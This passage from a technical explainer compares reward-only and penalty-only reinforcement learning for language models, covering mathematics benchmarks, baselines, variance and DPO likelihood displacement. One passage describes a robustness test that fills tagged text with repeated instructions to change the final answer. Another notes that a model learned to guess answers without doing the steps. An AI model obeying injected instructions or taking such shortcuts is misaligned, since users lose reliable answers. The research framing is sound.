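The result for Qwen3-4B is more striking. Zhu and colleagues trained the model in its non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning it writes before answering in thinking mode. Penalty-only training raised Pass@1 from about 80% to 94%, close to the 94.5% it reaches in thinking mode, while reward-only training brought no such improvement. The model could evidently already solve these problems when it reasoned at length, so the penalties seem to have made an existing ability available in non-thinking mode. Longer answers may partly explain this,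 since *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on wrong samples lengthens responses and training on right ones shortens them.

The Llama result is uncertain and a poor basis for any conclusion. According to third-party reading notes on the paper by Zhu and colleagues, every method made Llama worse and penalty-only training did the least damage, which conflicts with the abstract's claim of consistent improvement.

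### Why the freed probability might go to better answers

Zhu and colleagues explain their results through the pushes on the logits from the four-answer example, each multiplied by the sampled token's probability. If p(y) is that probability and p(v) the probability of any other token, a reward pushes the logits by these amounts:

- sampled token: p(y) × (1 − p(y))
- every other token: −p(v) × p(y)

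A reward pushes the sampled token's logit up and the other logits down, and a penalty does the reverse. In both cases the pushes sum to zero, and the other logits share the opposing push in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities. The researchers argue that the refinements in PPO and GRPO change the size of these pushes but not their direction. They derive three properties of penalties from the formulas.

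**Penalties barely push down tokens the model was confident in.** The factor 1 − p(y) makes the push tiny on the ordinary grammar and notation that make up much of a wrong solution. For example, a wrong solution of 300 tokens might have 290 with a probability of 0.99 and ten with a probability of 0.5. In the training runs, where the extra factor p(y) is absent at the start of each update, the ten less likely tokens receive pushes totalling 5.0 and the other 290 receive pushes totalling 2.9. Most of the penalty therefore falls where the model could easily have written something else.

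The researchers see this as protecting what the model learned in pretraining. However, the factor depends only on confidence, so it protects confident mistakes as much as grammar. If a model gives a false step a probability of 0.99, one penalty barely lowers it, and the alternatives that would gain probability are all very unlikely.

**The freed probability follows the model's existing preferences.** A penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. The researchers contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common training term that pushes a model to spread its probability more widely. In the four-answer example, penalizing the wrong answer C raises the logit of the right answer A by 0.30 and those of B and D by 0.10 each. A step of the same size towards higher entropy lowers C by 0.24, raises B and D by 0.11 each and raises A by only 0.01. The bonus helps unlikely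 answers most, whether or not they make sense, and it would lower C by the same amount if C were right.

**Penalty-only training stops updating the model once the errors stop.** If all eight sampled responses to a problem are correct and each uses a different method, penalty-only training makes no update, while reward-only training still makes those eight methods more likely at the expense of correct methods that weren't sampled. Reward updates also shrink as a token's probability approaches 1, but by then the model has little variety left.

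Measurements during training fit this account. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy on test problems dropped sharply under reward-only training and stayed close to the base model's under penalty-only training. Accuracy on the training problems rose quickly under rewards and slowly under penalties. Reward-only training also produced the highest share of problems with every response correct, and penalty-only training produced the lowest. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that rewards make the model overconfident.

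The formulas describe one sampled token after one piece of text, so they do not explain why penalty-only training raised accuracy by 12.5 points on MATH problems the model had not trained on. They also do not explain why rewards and penalties should have different effects, given that their simplest versions push the parameters in the same direction when averaged over every response a model might give.

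### Keeping a tenth of the reward

Zhu and colleagues report that performance fell noticeably when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of steps. They conclude that the built-in protection for the model's knowledge may not be enough in long runs and that some reward may be necessary. They also suggest using penalty-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their own remedy is Weighted-REINFORCE. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, multiplies the update from each response by its reward. The weighted version leaves the penalties alone and scales the rewards down by a factor λ:

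loss = λ × (loss on right responses) + (loss on wrong responses)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary REINFORCE, and λ = 0 gives penalty-only training. The researchers used λ = 0.1, so if a model gets six of eight responses right, the right ones have a total weight of 0.6 and the wrong ones a total weight of 2. Rewards outweigh penalties only when more than 10 in 11 responses are right, so the method behaves much like penalty-only training until the model has nearly mastered a problem.

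On MATH, the weighted version matched PPO's 76.6% on one try and scored 96.7% on 256 tries, just under the base model. It solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, one more than penalty-only training. On AMC 2023 it scored 97.5% on 256 tries, while the base model and penalty-only training both reached 100%. These differences are small. More usefully, the weighted version did not degrade over long training, which suggests that a small amount of reward adds stability that penalties alone don't provide. The researchers recommend it as an alternative to more complex algorithms when the model is already strong, as with the Qwen models.

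### Longer reasoning and other exams

Mu and colleagues asked a similar question about models that write very long solutions. They used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length. They trained these with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To separate the effect of rewarding right answers from that of penalizing wrong ones, they calculated every response's weight in the usual way, then deleted either the right or the wrong responses before updating the model.

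Because of this order, the right responses still influence penalty-only training. Each wrong response has a weight of −0.58 if two of eight responses are right, and −1.73 if six are. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, whereas Zhu and colleagues' method would penalize all eight. Mu and colleagues' version therefore penalizes wrong responses only on problems that the model sometimes solves, where right answers can gain the probability that wrong ones lose. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each training problem, only 46.9% of the problems produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

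The researchers tested the models on two contests similar to the training data, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and on four sets they call out-of-domain: AIME 2025, Chinese college-entrance mathematics (GaoKao), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the science and mathematics parts of a broad knowledge test (MMLU-STEM). They also added noise to the contest problems by telling the model to ignore any text between certain tags, then filling the tags with many copies of an instruction to add 1 to the final answer or multiply it by 7. The scores below are Pass@1, in percent.

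| Model | Responses used in training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Out-of-domain average | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 28.8 | 62.7 | 41.3 | 38.5 |
| 1.5B | Right and wrong | 36.4 | 71.1 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| 1.5B | Wrong only | 35.0 | 68.8 | 46.1 | 45.4 |
| 1.5B | Right only | 34.0 | 69.5 | 44.1 | 39.7 |
| 7B | None | 55.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 | 42.6 |
| 7B | Right and wrong | 54.4 | 84.9 | 64.7 | 44.4 |
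| 7B | Wrong only | 54.9 | 85.1 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| 7B | Right only | 49.2 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that right responses mainly help a model fit its training data, while wrong responses help it generalize and resist noise. Their strongest evidence concerns noise. In the 1.5B model, noise lowered the score by 11.4 points after standard training and 12.1 after reward-only training, but only 6.5 after penalty-only training. That is slightly less than the 7.3-point drop before any of this training.

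The claim about fitting is weaker. It rests partly on a test on training problems, where the 7B model scored lowest after reward-only training (68.8%, against 71.1% after penalty-only training and 70.4% before training). The near-tie between penalty-only and standard training on AIME 2024 is also less impressive for the 7B model, because neither method improved on its starting score.

The researchers then trained the 1.5B model in three stages, raising the maximum response length from 8,192 tokens to 16,384 and then 24,576.

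| Responses used in the three stages | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-STEM | GaoKao | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.8 | 62.7 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 44.2 | 81.8 | 38.5 |
| Right and wrong throughout | 40.5 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 44.0 |
| Wrong only throughout | 40.2 | 71.5 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 85.0 | 47.7 |
| Wrong only, then both in the last stage | 40.3 | 71.1 | 28.3 | 20.8 | 57.3 | 85.4 | 48.2 |

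A model that trained only on its wrong answers through all three stages came within a point of standard training on both familiar contests. The gap on AIME 2025 is too small to matter, because a similar model's average on that contest varied by up to 2.8 points when the researchers repeated a 64-run evaluation four times. The model generalized better on the noisy problems and on one of the four out-of-domain sets, MMLU-STEM, but did slightly worse on the other three.

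These runs lasted roughly 1,700 to 1,900 steps, far beyond the point at which Zhu and colleagues saw penalty-only training decline. The two groups weighted their penalties differently, which may be part of the reason. Mu and colleagues still reach a similar recommendation. They got the best overall balance by using penalties alone for the first two stages and both signals in the last, and they compare the penalty-only stages to pretraining that clears away poor responses.

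Their explanation is a sketch of probability curves, without a derivation. Rewards concentrate probability on the good answers found in training, which works well if those answers represent the real task. Penalties flatten the curve around bad answers and leave the rest spread out, so the model still covers good answers missing from the training data. The sketch fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties preserve variety, but it does not explain why a single try should succeed more often on MMLU-STEM, since spreading probability more widely does not necessarily make a model more accurate.

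Response length is another possible explanation. GRPO averages the update over each response's tokens, so it punishes short wrong answers harder than long ones, and penalty-only training pushes a model towards longer answers. The researchers reran the experiment with a corrected version of GRPO and report that the trends held, but penalty-only training lost its small lead over reward-only training on AIME 2024 (33.2% against 33.7%). The rerun covered only AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, so length could still account for some of the gain on MMLU-STEM or with noise.

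### How broad the claim is

These experiments rule out the strictest form of the suppression view, at least for mathematics, because a penalty that only removed particular wrong solutions to the training problems would not have raised accuracy on new ones. But the models may have improved partly by learning to format their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt asked for a final answer inside a box, and a correct answer in the wrong format can be marked wrong. The GPQA scores of 15% to 21% may reflect a similar problem. The test normally offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model may have scored lower because it often failed to give an answer that the checking program could read.

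Neither group claims that penalties give a model abilities it lacked, and Zhu and colleagues state that penalty-only training refines existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviours. They acknowledge that they tested mostly Qwen models and only right-or-wrong rewards, so the findings may not extend to graded scores or feedback on individual steps. Mu and colleagues also started from Qwen-based models, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Later work found narrower benefits. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, penalty-only training merely matched a standard method at 32 tries on one Qwen model. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), reward-only training did better on logic tasks where the models were weak.

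Mu and colleagues use "generalization" about as narrowly as Zhu and colleagues do. They mean answering other exam questions on one try, and two of their four out-of-domain sets are mathematics exams. Their noise test comes closest to measuring a change in conduct, because it tests whether a model follows an instruction to ignore distracting text, but they score only whether the mathematics is right. Neither study tests whether penalizing one kind of unwanted conduct, such as deception, reduces other kinds.

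Mu and colleagues also found a case where adding correct examples did not help. They took problems that a 1.5B model rarely solved and replaced some of its wrong responses with correct solutions from a much larger model. Training on this mixture did not improve AIME 2024 results over continuing ordinary training on the same problems. The researchers suggest that the problems were beyond the model's capacity, or that reinforcement learning mainly makes correct reasoning more likely when the model can already produce it.

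## The case that the sign of the signal is not what matters

On average, reward-only and penalty-only training push a model in exactly the same direction if the model learns from responses it has just written and a program marks each one right or wrong. The chance of a right response and the chance of a wrong one then sum to 1, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. On this view, the differences that researchers measure, including those in the mathematics experiments, come from details of training such as how many responses each update uses and how large the steps are.

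### Why the two average updates are equal

Let P be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and write ∇ for the gradient.

1. When the model samples a right response y, reward-only training moves the parameters along ∇log p(y). When y is wrong, it does nothing.
2. The model samples y with probability p(y), so the average update is the sum of p(y) × ∇log p(y) over all right responses. Since p(y) × ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y), the sum is ∇P.
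3. Penalty-only training moves the parameters against ∇log p(y) when y is wrong. The same reasoning gives an average update of −∇(1 − P).
4. The 1 is a constant, so −∇(1 − P) equals ∇P.

For a single prompt, Zhu and colleagues' reward-only loss is −P and their penalty-only loss is 1 − P. The two losses differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient.

The four-answer example shows the cancellation. A and B are right, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and C and D are wrong, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.10. Each row for a single answer gives the pushes on the four logits, multiplied by the probability that the model samples that answer.

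| Step | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +0.21 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Reward B | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Reward-only average** | **+0.18** | **+0.06** | **−0.20** | **−0.04** |
| Penalize C | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Penalize D | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| **Penalty-only average** | **+0.18** | **+0.06** | **−0.20** | **−0.04** |

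On average, training with rewards and training with penalties raise B's logit by the same amount and lower D's by the same amount. The side effects of single steps, such as the fall in B's logit after a reward for A, disappear in these averages. The claim that rewards narrow a model's answers and penalties keep them varied is based on those side effects.

The equality also holds for the model's parameters, so it covers an update's effects on other prompts. If penalties generalize differently from rewards, the cause must be something that happens in real training but not in the average update.

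### The baseline decides which responses get a push

The same derivation works for any pair of weights. If every right response has weight w and every wrong one has weight v, the average update is (w − v) × ∇P, so only the gap between the weights matters. Rewards of 1 and 0 have a gap of 1, and so do rewards of 0 and −1. Weighted-REINFORCE, with weights of 0.1 and −1, has a gap of 1.1.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward shifts the weights on right and wrong responses by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a baseline of 0 gives reward-only training and a baseline of 1 gives penalty-only training. Zhu and colleagues' training software normalizes the weights in each batch by default, and subtracting the average from a batch of only right responses leaves every weight at zero. They had to turn normalization off for the model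 to learn anything.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline biases the update if it depends on the sampled response. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, depends on it slightly because the average includes that response's own reward. With eight responses per problem, this shortens the average update by an eighth but does not change its direction.

Deleting responses after subtracting the group average, as Mu and colleagues did, has a larger effect. Right and wrong responses then carry equal total weight within a group, but the average gradient of a right response is ∇P divided by P, and that of a wrong response is −∇P divided by 1 − P. The average reward-only step is therefore nine times as long as the penalty-only step on a problem the model solves one time in ten, and one-ninth as long on a problem it solves nine times in ten. Reward-only training in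 this form concentrates on hard problems and penalty-only training on nearly mastered ones, which could account for some of the differences that Mu and colleagues attribute to the responses themselves.

### How noisy each version is

Two kinds of training can have the same average update but differ in how much individual updates vary around it. A common measure of this noise is the mean squared size of an update. If no single response dominates, every response's gradient has about the same size, taken here as 1. Reward-only training then makes an update of size 1 with probability P, and penalty-only training with probability 1 − P, so their mean squared sizes are P and 1 − P. With a baseline equal to P, the mean squared size is P × (1 − P)² + (1 − P) × P² = P(1 − P).

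| Chance of a right response (P) | Reward-only (baseline 0) | Penalty-only (baseline 1) | Baseline equal to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Suppose the model writes 800 responses to a problem that it solves one time in a hundred. Reward-only training makes about eight updates, all towards right responses. Penalty-only training makes about 792, most of which cancel out and leave the same average direction. It would need roughly a hundred times as many responses to estimate that direction equally precisely. When the model is right nine times in ten, reward-only training is noisier. Setting the baseline at P does at least as well as either in every row, which is one reason most methods use an average as the baseline.

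These figures rely heavily on the assumption that no response dominates. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that a baseline equal to the average reward does not always reduce noise. With only two possible answers, that baseline is noisier than no baseline once the right answer's probability passes two thirds. Penalties can also become noisier than rewards. If the right answer has probability 0.9, the squared gradient on its logit averages 0.009 under reward-only training and 0.081 under penalty-only training, which is nine times as noisy. Rewarding an answer that the model almost always gives hardly changes anything, while each rare penalty is a large step. A long mathematical solution almost never has a probability near 0.9, so the table is the better guide there. A short stock reply is closer to the case with two answers.

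### What breaks the equality in real training

The equality describes an infinitely large sample and an infinitely small step. Real training departs from it in at least four ways.

Suppose a model has two right answers to a problem, each with probability 0.5. With reward-only training, the average update is zero, but a batch of only eight samples splits evenly just 27% of the time. If the split is five to three, the update raises one answer's logit by 0.125 and lowers the other's by the same amount, which makes the first answer more likely to lead again in the next round. Over many rounds, the model can drift towards a single answer, although both earn the same reward. Penalty-only training and GRPO make no update here. Such drift would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw variety fall fastest under reward-only training.

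PPO and GRPO usually take several steps on each batch of responses. They multiply each token's push by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, which Zhu and colleagues used, a rewarded token gets no further push once its ratio passes 1.2, and a penalized token gets none once its ratio falls below 0.8. Until then, pushes on rewarded tokens grow by up to a fifth and pushes on penalized tokens shrink by up to a fifth, so the two are no longer equal and opposite.

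Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so noisier gradients lead to shorter steps in the direction of the average gradient. In the case in the first row of the table, if noise dominates the gradient, Adam would move the model about a tenth as far in that direction under penalties as under rewards.

**Off-policy data.** The cancellation requires that wrong responses appear in training as often as the current model would write them. Suppose the responses come from a fixed dataset in which A, B, C and D have shares of 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30. The average reward-only update is the same as before. The penalty-only update becomes +0.18, +0.06, 0 and −0.24, so penalty-only training no longer pushes down C, the model's most common mistake.

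*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, in off-policy training, the baseline itself affects what the model learns. A baseline below zero moves the model towards the distribution that produced the responses, and one above zero moves it away. This effect vanishes when the responses come from the current model. The paper's own off-policy method therefore treats good and bad responses differently.

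*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on responses deliberately sampled to be bad, with their average reward as the baseline. Training raised the probability of bad responses that scored above this average, and the model soon learned to write them. A higher baseline helped because it penalized those responses instead. If the samples had come from the model itself, the choice of baseline would not have changed the average update.

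Researchers disagree on how much these departures matter. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on science problems using only GRPO's positive updates or only its negative ones. Both versions performed about as well as ordinary GRPO, whether the training set had 8 problems or 1,024. They used only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 tries, which excludes many of the extreme cases where the noise differs most.

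*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found large differences in similar comparisons on three models. Under reward-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on its training problems dropped sharply before recovering, because the model had begun to guess answers without working through the steps. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either signal alone reduced accuracy on the training problems, and only the combination raised it steadily. The average update raises the chance of a right answer under either signal, so a falling score means training had strayed far from the average. The two studies used different models and problems, and neither isolates which departure from the average is responsible.

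### Baselines that commit early and baselines that keep exploring

The clearest evidence that a baseline can change the outcome without changing the average comes from learners much simpler than language models. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. In its main example, the three options give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent starts by choosing the best option about 0.6% of the time, the second 12% and the worst 88%.

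In one experiment, researchers calculated the baseline that makes an agent's updates least noisy, then raised it by 0.5 in one set of runs and lowered it by 0.5 in another. The average update and the amount of noise are the same in both sets, so neither can explain a difference between them. With the lower baseline, the agent quickly settled on one option, and in some of the 15 runs it was the one with a reward of 0.7 instead of the best one. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option, though sometimes more slowly. The least noisy baseline also led some runs to the wrong option.

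The reason is the sign of each update. With a baseline of 0.5, choosing the second option gives a weight of +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it again and may never try the best option enough to learn that it is better. With a baseline of 0.8, the second option gets −0.1 and the best one +0.2. Chung and colleagues call the first case committal and the second non-committal. They prove that in this example any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best option with probability 1, while the least noisy baseline can leave the agent stuck on a worse one. In a simpler test with two options, whose rewards were 1 and 0, they set the baseline at −1 so that the agent reinforced whatever it chose. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs ended on the worse option.

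The same pattern appeared in a small maze of four rooms, where the best goal was in the farthest room and two poorer ones lay on the way. Lower baselines made the agent's choices predictable sooner and often left it with a poor strategy. With the lowest baseline, it ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more reward but did not settle fully on the best route.

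The proofs concern natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen option, so rare choices cause very large steps. Under the ordinary gradient, the agent with two options eventually reaches the better one, although it can stay near the worse one for a long time. Language models train with ordinary gradients, clipped and rescaled, so the theorems do not apply to them directly. A follow-up paper, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that using the average reward as the baseline is enough for the natural gradient to reach the best option. The baseline mainly makes the updates less aggressive, and the noise remains unbounded with or without it.

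When answers are marked only right (1) or wrong (0), a baseline between 0 and 1 never reinforces a wrong answer, so a language model in RLVR can't get trapped as the bandit does. It can still commit early to whichever right answers it happens to sample first, like the drift in the example with two right answers. With graded scores, the model can get trapped too.

These results support part of the view but count against a strong version of it. The average update is the same for every baseline, as the view requires, but where training ends up can depend on whether the learner makes a mediocre choice more or less likely. Chung and colleagues conclude that a good baseline gives good choices positive weights and the others negative ones. On this account the sign does matter, but it is the sign after subtracting the baseline, not the sign of the original reward.

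### The arbitrary zero point

A commenter on Turner's post on prohibitions doubted that positive and negative reinforcement differ in principle, since moving the zero point of reward should not affect the choice between two actions if the difference between their rewards stays the same. Turner replied that this is true only of optimal policies, which already act in the best way for their reward. In an agent that is still learning, a reward strengthens the tendencies that led to an action and a penalty weakens them, so the path of learning can affect how the agent generalizes. The commenter accepted this but thought it still useful to ask what the optimal policy would do, and then what stops an agent from reaching it.

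Turner and the commenter are each partly right. Turner's reply understates the commenter's case, because with on-policy sampling, moving the zero point leaves the average update unchanged at every stage of learning, not just at the optimum. But a baby learns from individual tries. Suppose it walks up to some juice instead of staying where it is. If approaching counts as +1 and staying as 0, this first try makes approaching more likely. If approaching counts as −1 and staying as −2, the difference is the same, but the first try makes approaching less likely, and the baby discovers that staying is worse only when it stays. Chung and colleagues' agents behave this way, which supports Turner's view of the path of learning. Their experiments do not test his further claim about which broader tendencies an agent acquires.

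A reward model trained on preferences between pairs of responses learns only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the preferences equally well, so no score shows by itself whether a response is good. Subtracting the batch average sets a zero point, so the sign of a response's reward can depend on the rest of its batch. A decent response can come out negative because the other responses to its prompt are excellent, or because its prompt is hard and most of the batch's prompts are easier. In the second case, training may penalize every response to the hard prompt, including the best. With enough samples, the model would still improve on that prompt because worse responses receive larger penalties, but a batch may contain only one response to it.

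A baseline set at the average score can also reward a failed response. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four failed responses that score −2, −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.75, so the last one earns a reward of +0.75 for being the least bad. CoRPO keeps the baseline from falling below the lowest score that counts as correct, so failed responses never gain probability directly. Garg, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions. They report that models trained this way on code did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and that those trained on mathematics did better on code. They attribute this to consistent penalties for failure. However, their baseline depends partly on the scores in the sample, so it also changes the average update, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign.

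### Signals that do not cover every response

The equality holds only if the rewarded and penalized responses together include every possible response. In the four-answer example, A and B are right and C and D are wrong. If a developer rewards only A, the average pushes on A, B, C and D are +0.21, −0.03, −0.15 and −0.03, so B is pushed down even though it is right. If the developer instead penalizes only C, the pushes are +0.15, +0.05, −0.25 and +0.05, so D is pushed up even though it is wrong. If training continued until each goal was fully met, the first model would always answer A. The second would never answer C, but the penalty would not determine how it divides its answers among the other three.

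Changing the baseline can turn a penalty on C into a reward for everything except C, or a reward for A into a penalty on everything except A, but it cannot turn a penalty on C into a reward for A alone. The difference doesn't matter in mathematics, where every answer that isn't wrong is right. It matters a great deal for conduct, because penalizing threats is equivalent, on average, to rewarding every reply without a threat, including evasive, empty and unreadable ones. Rewarding polite and useful replies is a much narrower goal. This is a reason not to treat the success of penalty-only training in mathematics as evidence that penalties alone would teach good conduct.

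Many signals fall between these cases. Suppose a judge marks some responses good, some bad and the rest neutral, and neutral responses get neither reward nor penalty. Reward-only training raises the chance of a good response, while penalty-only training raises the chance of a good or neutral one. If the model rarely writes neutral responses and training doesn't make them more common, the two goals nearly coincide. The more common neutral responses are or become, the further the two goals diverge. Preference pairs are an extreme case, because each pair marks two responses and leaves all others unmarked.

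## Where the probability taken from a bad output goes

The three views differ on which outputs gain the probability that a penalty takes from a bad one. Researchers have studied this most closely in preference optimization, where by 2024 several groups had noticed that the preferred response often loses probability along with the rejected one.

### The DPO loss, term by term

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. For a prompt with a preferred response w and a rejected response r, the loss is:

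loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/q(w)) − log(p(r)/q(r))])

- **p(w) and p(r)** are the probabilities that the current model gives the two responses.
- **q(w) and q(r)** are the probabilities under the frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was when preference training began.
- **log(p(w)/q(w))** is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since then. It starts at zero and becomes positive if the response becomes more likely.
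- **The bracket** is the gap between the two changes.
- **β** scales the gap. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range.
- **σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)** turns the scaled gap into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that a person would prefer w to r.

At the start the gap is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

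DPO comes from the problem of finding a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference copy. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by a total, Z, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z depends on every possible response, but it cancels in the DPO loss, which uses only the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair. This cancellation reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also removes all information about other responses from the loss.

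Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss results even if the original problem keeps the model near the reference copy only on responses in the dataset and leaves it unconstrained on all others.

### How hard the loss pushes on each response

Feng, Qin and colleagues asked whether the loss treats the two responses evenly. They wrote x₁ for p(w)/q(w) and x₂ for p(r)/q(r), which turns the loss into −log(x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)). Its derivatives are:

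- with respect to x₁: −β x₂^β / (x₁ × (x₁^β + x₂^β))
- with respect to x₂: +β x₂^β / (x₂ × (x₁^β + x₂^β))

The two partial derivatives of the loss differ only in sign and in whether x₁ or x₂ is at the front of the denominator, so the loss's sensitivity to the preferred response divided by its sensitivity to the rejected one is x₂/x₁. This ratio is 1 at the start of training and drops below 1 as x₂ falls below x₁. If x₁ is 1.2 and x₂ is 0.3, a small change in x₂ affects the loss four times as much as an equal change in x₁. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid rejected responses faster than it teaches the model to produce preferred ones. They support this with the derivation and a plot of the gradient, and leave experiments to future work.

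This conclusion depends on whether changes are measured in probability or log-probability. Lowering x₂ from 0.3 to 0.2 removes a third of the rejected response's probability, while raising x₁ from 1.2 to 1.3 adds only 8% to the preferred one's. Multiplying the derivatives above by x₁ and x₂ respectively gives the derivatives with respect to log-probability, which both have size β x₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) but opposite signs. Tuan and Wang obtain the same form for the gradient on the model's parameters, in which a single factor multiplies the gradient of log p(w) minus the gradient of log p(r). This is consistent with *3D-Properties* (2024), which found that the gradient for the rejected response's probability grows extremely large as that probability shrinks, while the gradients on the logits of single tokens stay stable.

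Feng and colleagues' ratio is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that training changes the parameters mainly because of the rejected response. It also doesn't explain why preferred responses lose probability. The derivative for x₁ is always negative, so on its own it predicts that the probability of preferred responses will rise slowly.

Even log-probability is asymmetric, since it can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. If a preferred response has a probability of 0.40, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.92. After that, the gap between the two responses can grow only if the rejected response's log-probability falls. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep improving as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the probability of the preferred one. The ceiling matters less for a response of several hundred tokens, because its log-probability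 usually starts far below zero.

### One loss, three outcomes

Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.40 and all other responses share the remaining 0.20. The table shows three ways of widening the gap from 0 to 2, with β set to 1.

| Outcome | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Both fall (log-probabilities change by −1 and −3) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
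| Preferred stays, rejected falls (0 and −2) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls (+0.64 and −1.36) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The loss improves by the same amount in all three cases. When the probabilities of both responses fall, the preferred response ends up with a probability of only 0.15, and the model writes something other than these two responses five times out of six. Whether that is a problem depends on what the other responses are.

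If training could adjust each response's logit separately, the preferred response's probability would always rise. A step along the gradient of the gap would raise its logit, lower the rejected response's logit by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, as in the last row of the table. So when the preferred response's probability falls, it must be because responses share parameters.

### How similar responses fall together

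Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name likelihood displacement to a drop in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To find out whether long responses or large datasets are needed for the preferred response's probability to drop, they tested the simplest case they could. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with a single token. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

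| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
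| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred answer. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite of the preferred answer.

This happens because of how a model computes logits. Before each token, the model has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its unembedding, and the token's logit measures how closely the two lists align. Suppose each list has only one number, which represents how negative the word is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". The loss falls as the logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", so training moves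 the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1. A step of size 1 changes the logits by −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1. But if "No" and "Never" each started with a probability of 0.40 and "Yes" with 0.20, "No" drops to 0.03 and "Yes" rises to 0.95.

In real models, these lists have thousands of numbers and training also changes the unembeddings, but Razin and colleagues derive the same rule for this case. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembeddings align best with the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If those two unembeddings are very similar, little of the difference points towards the preferred token's. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the internal states directly, which isn't true of real networks.

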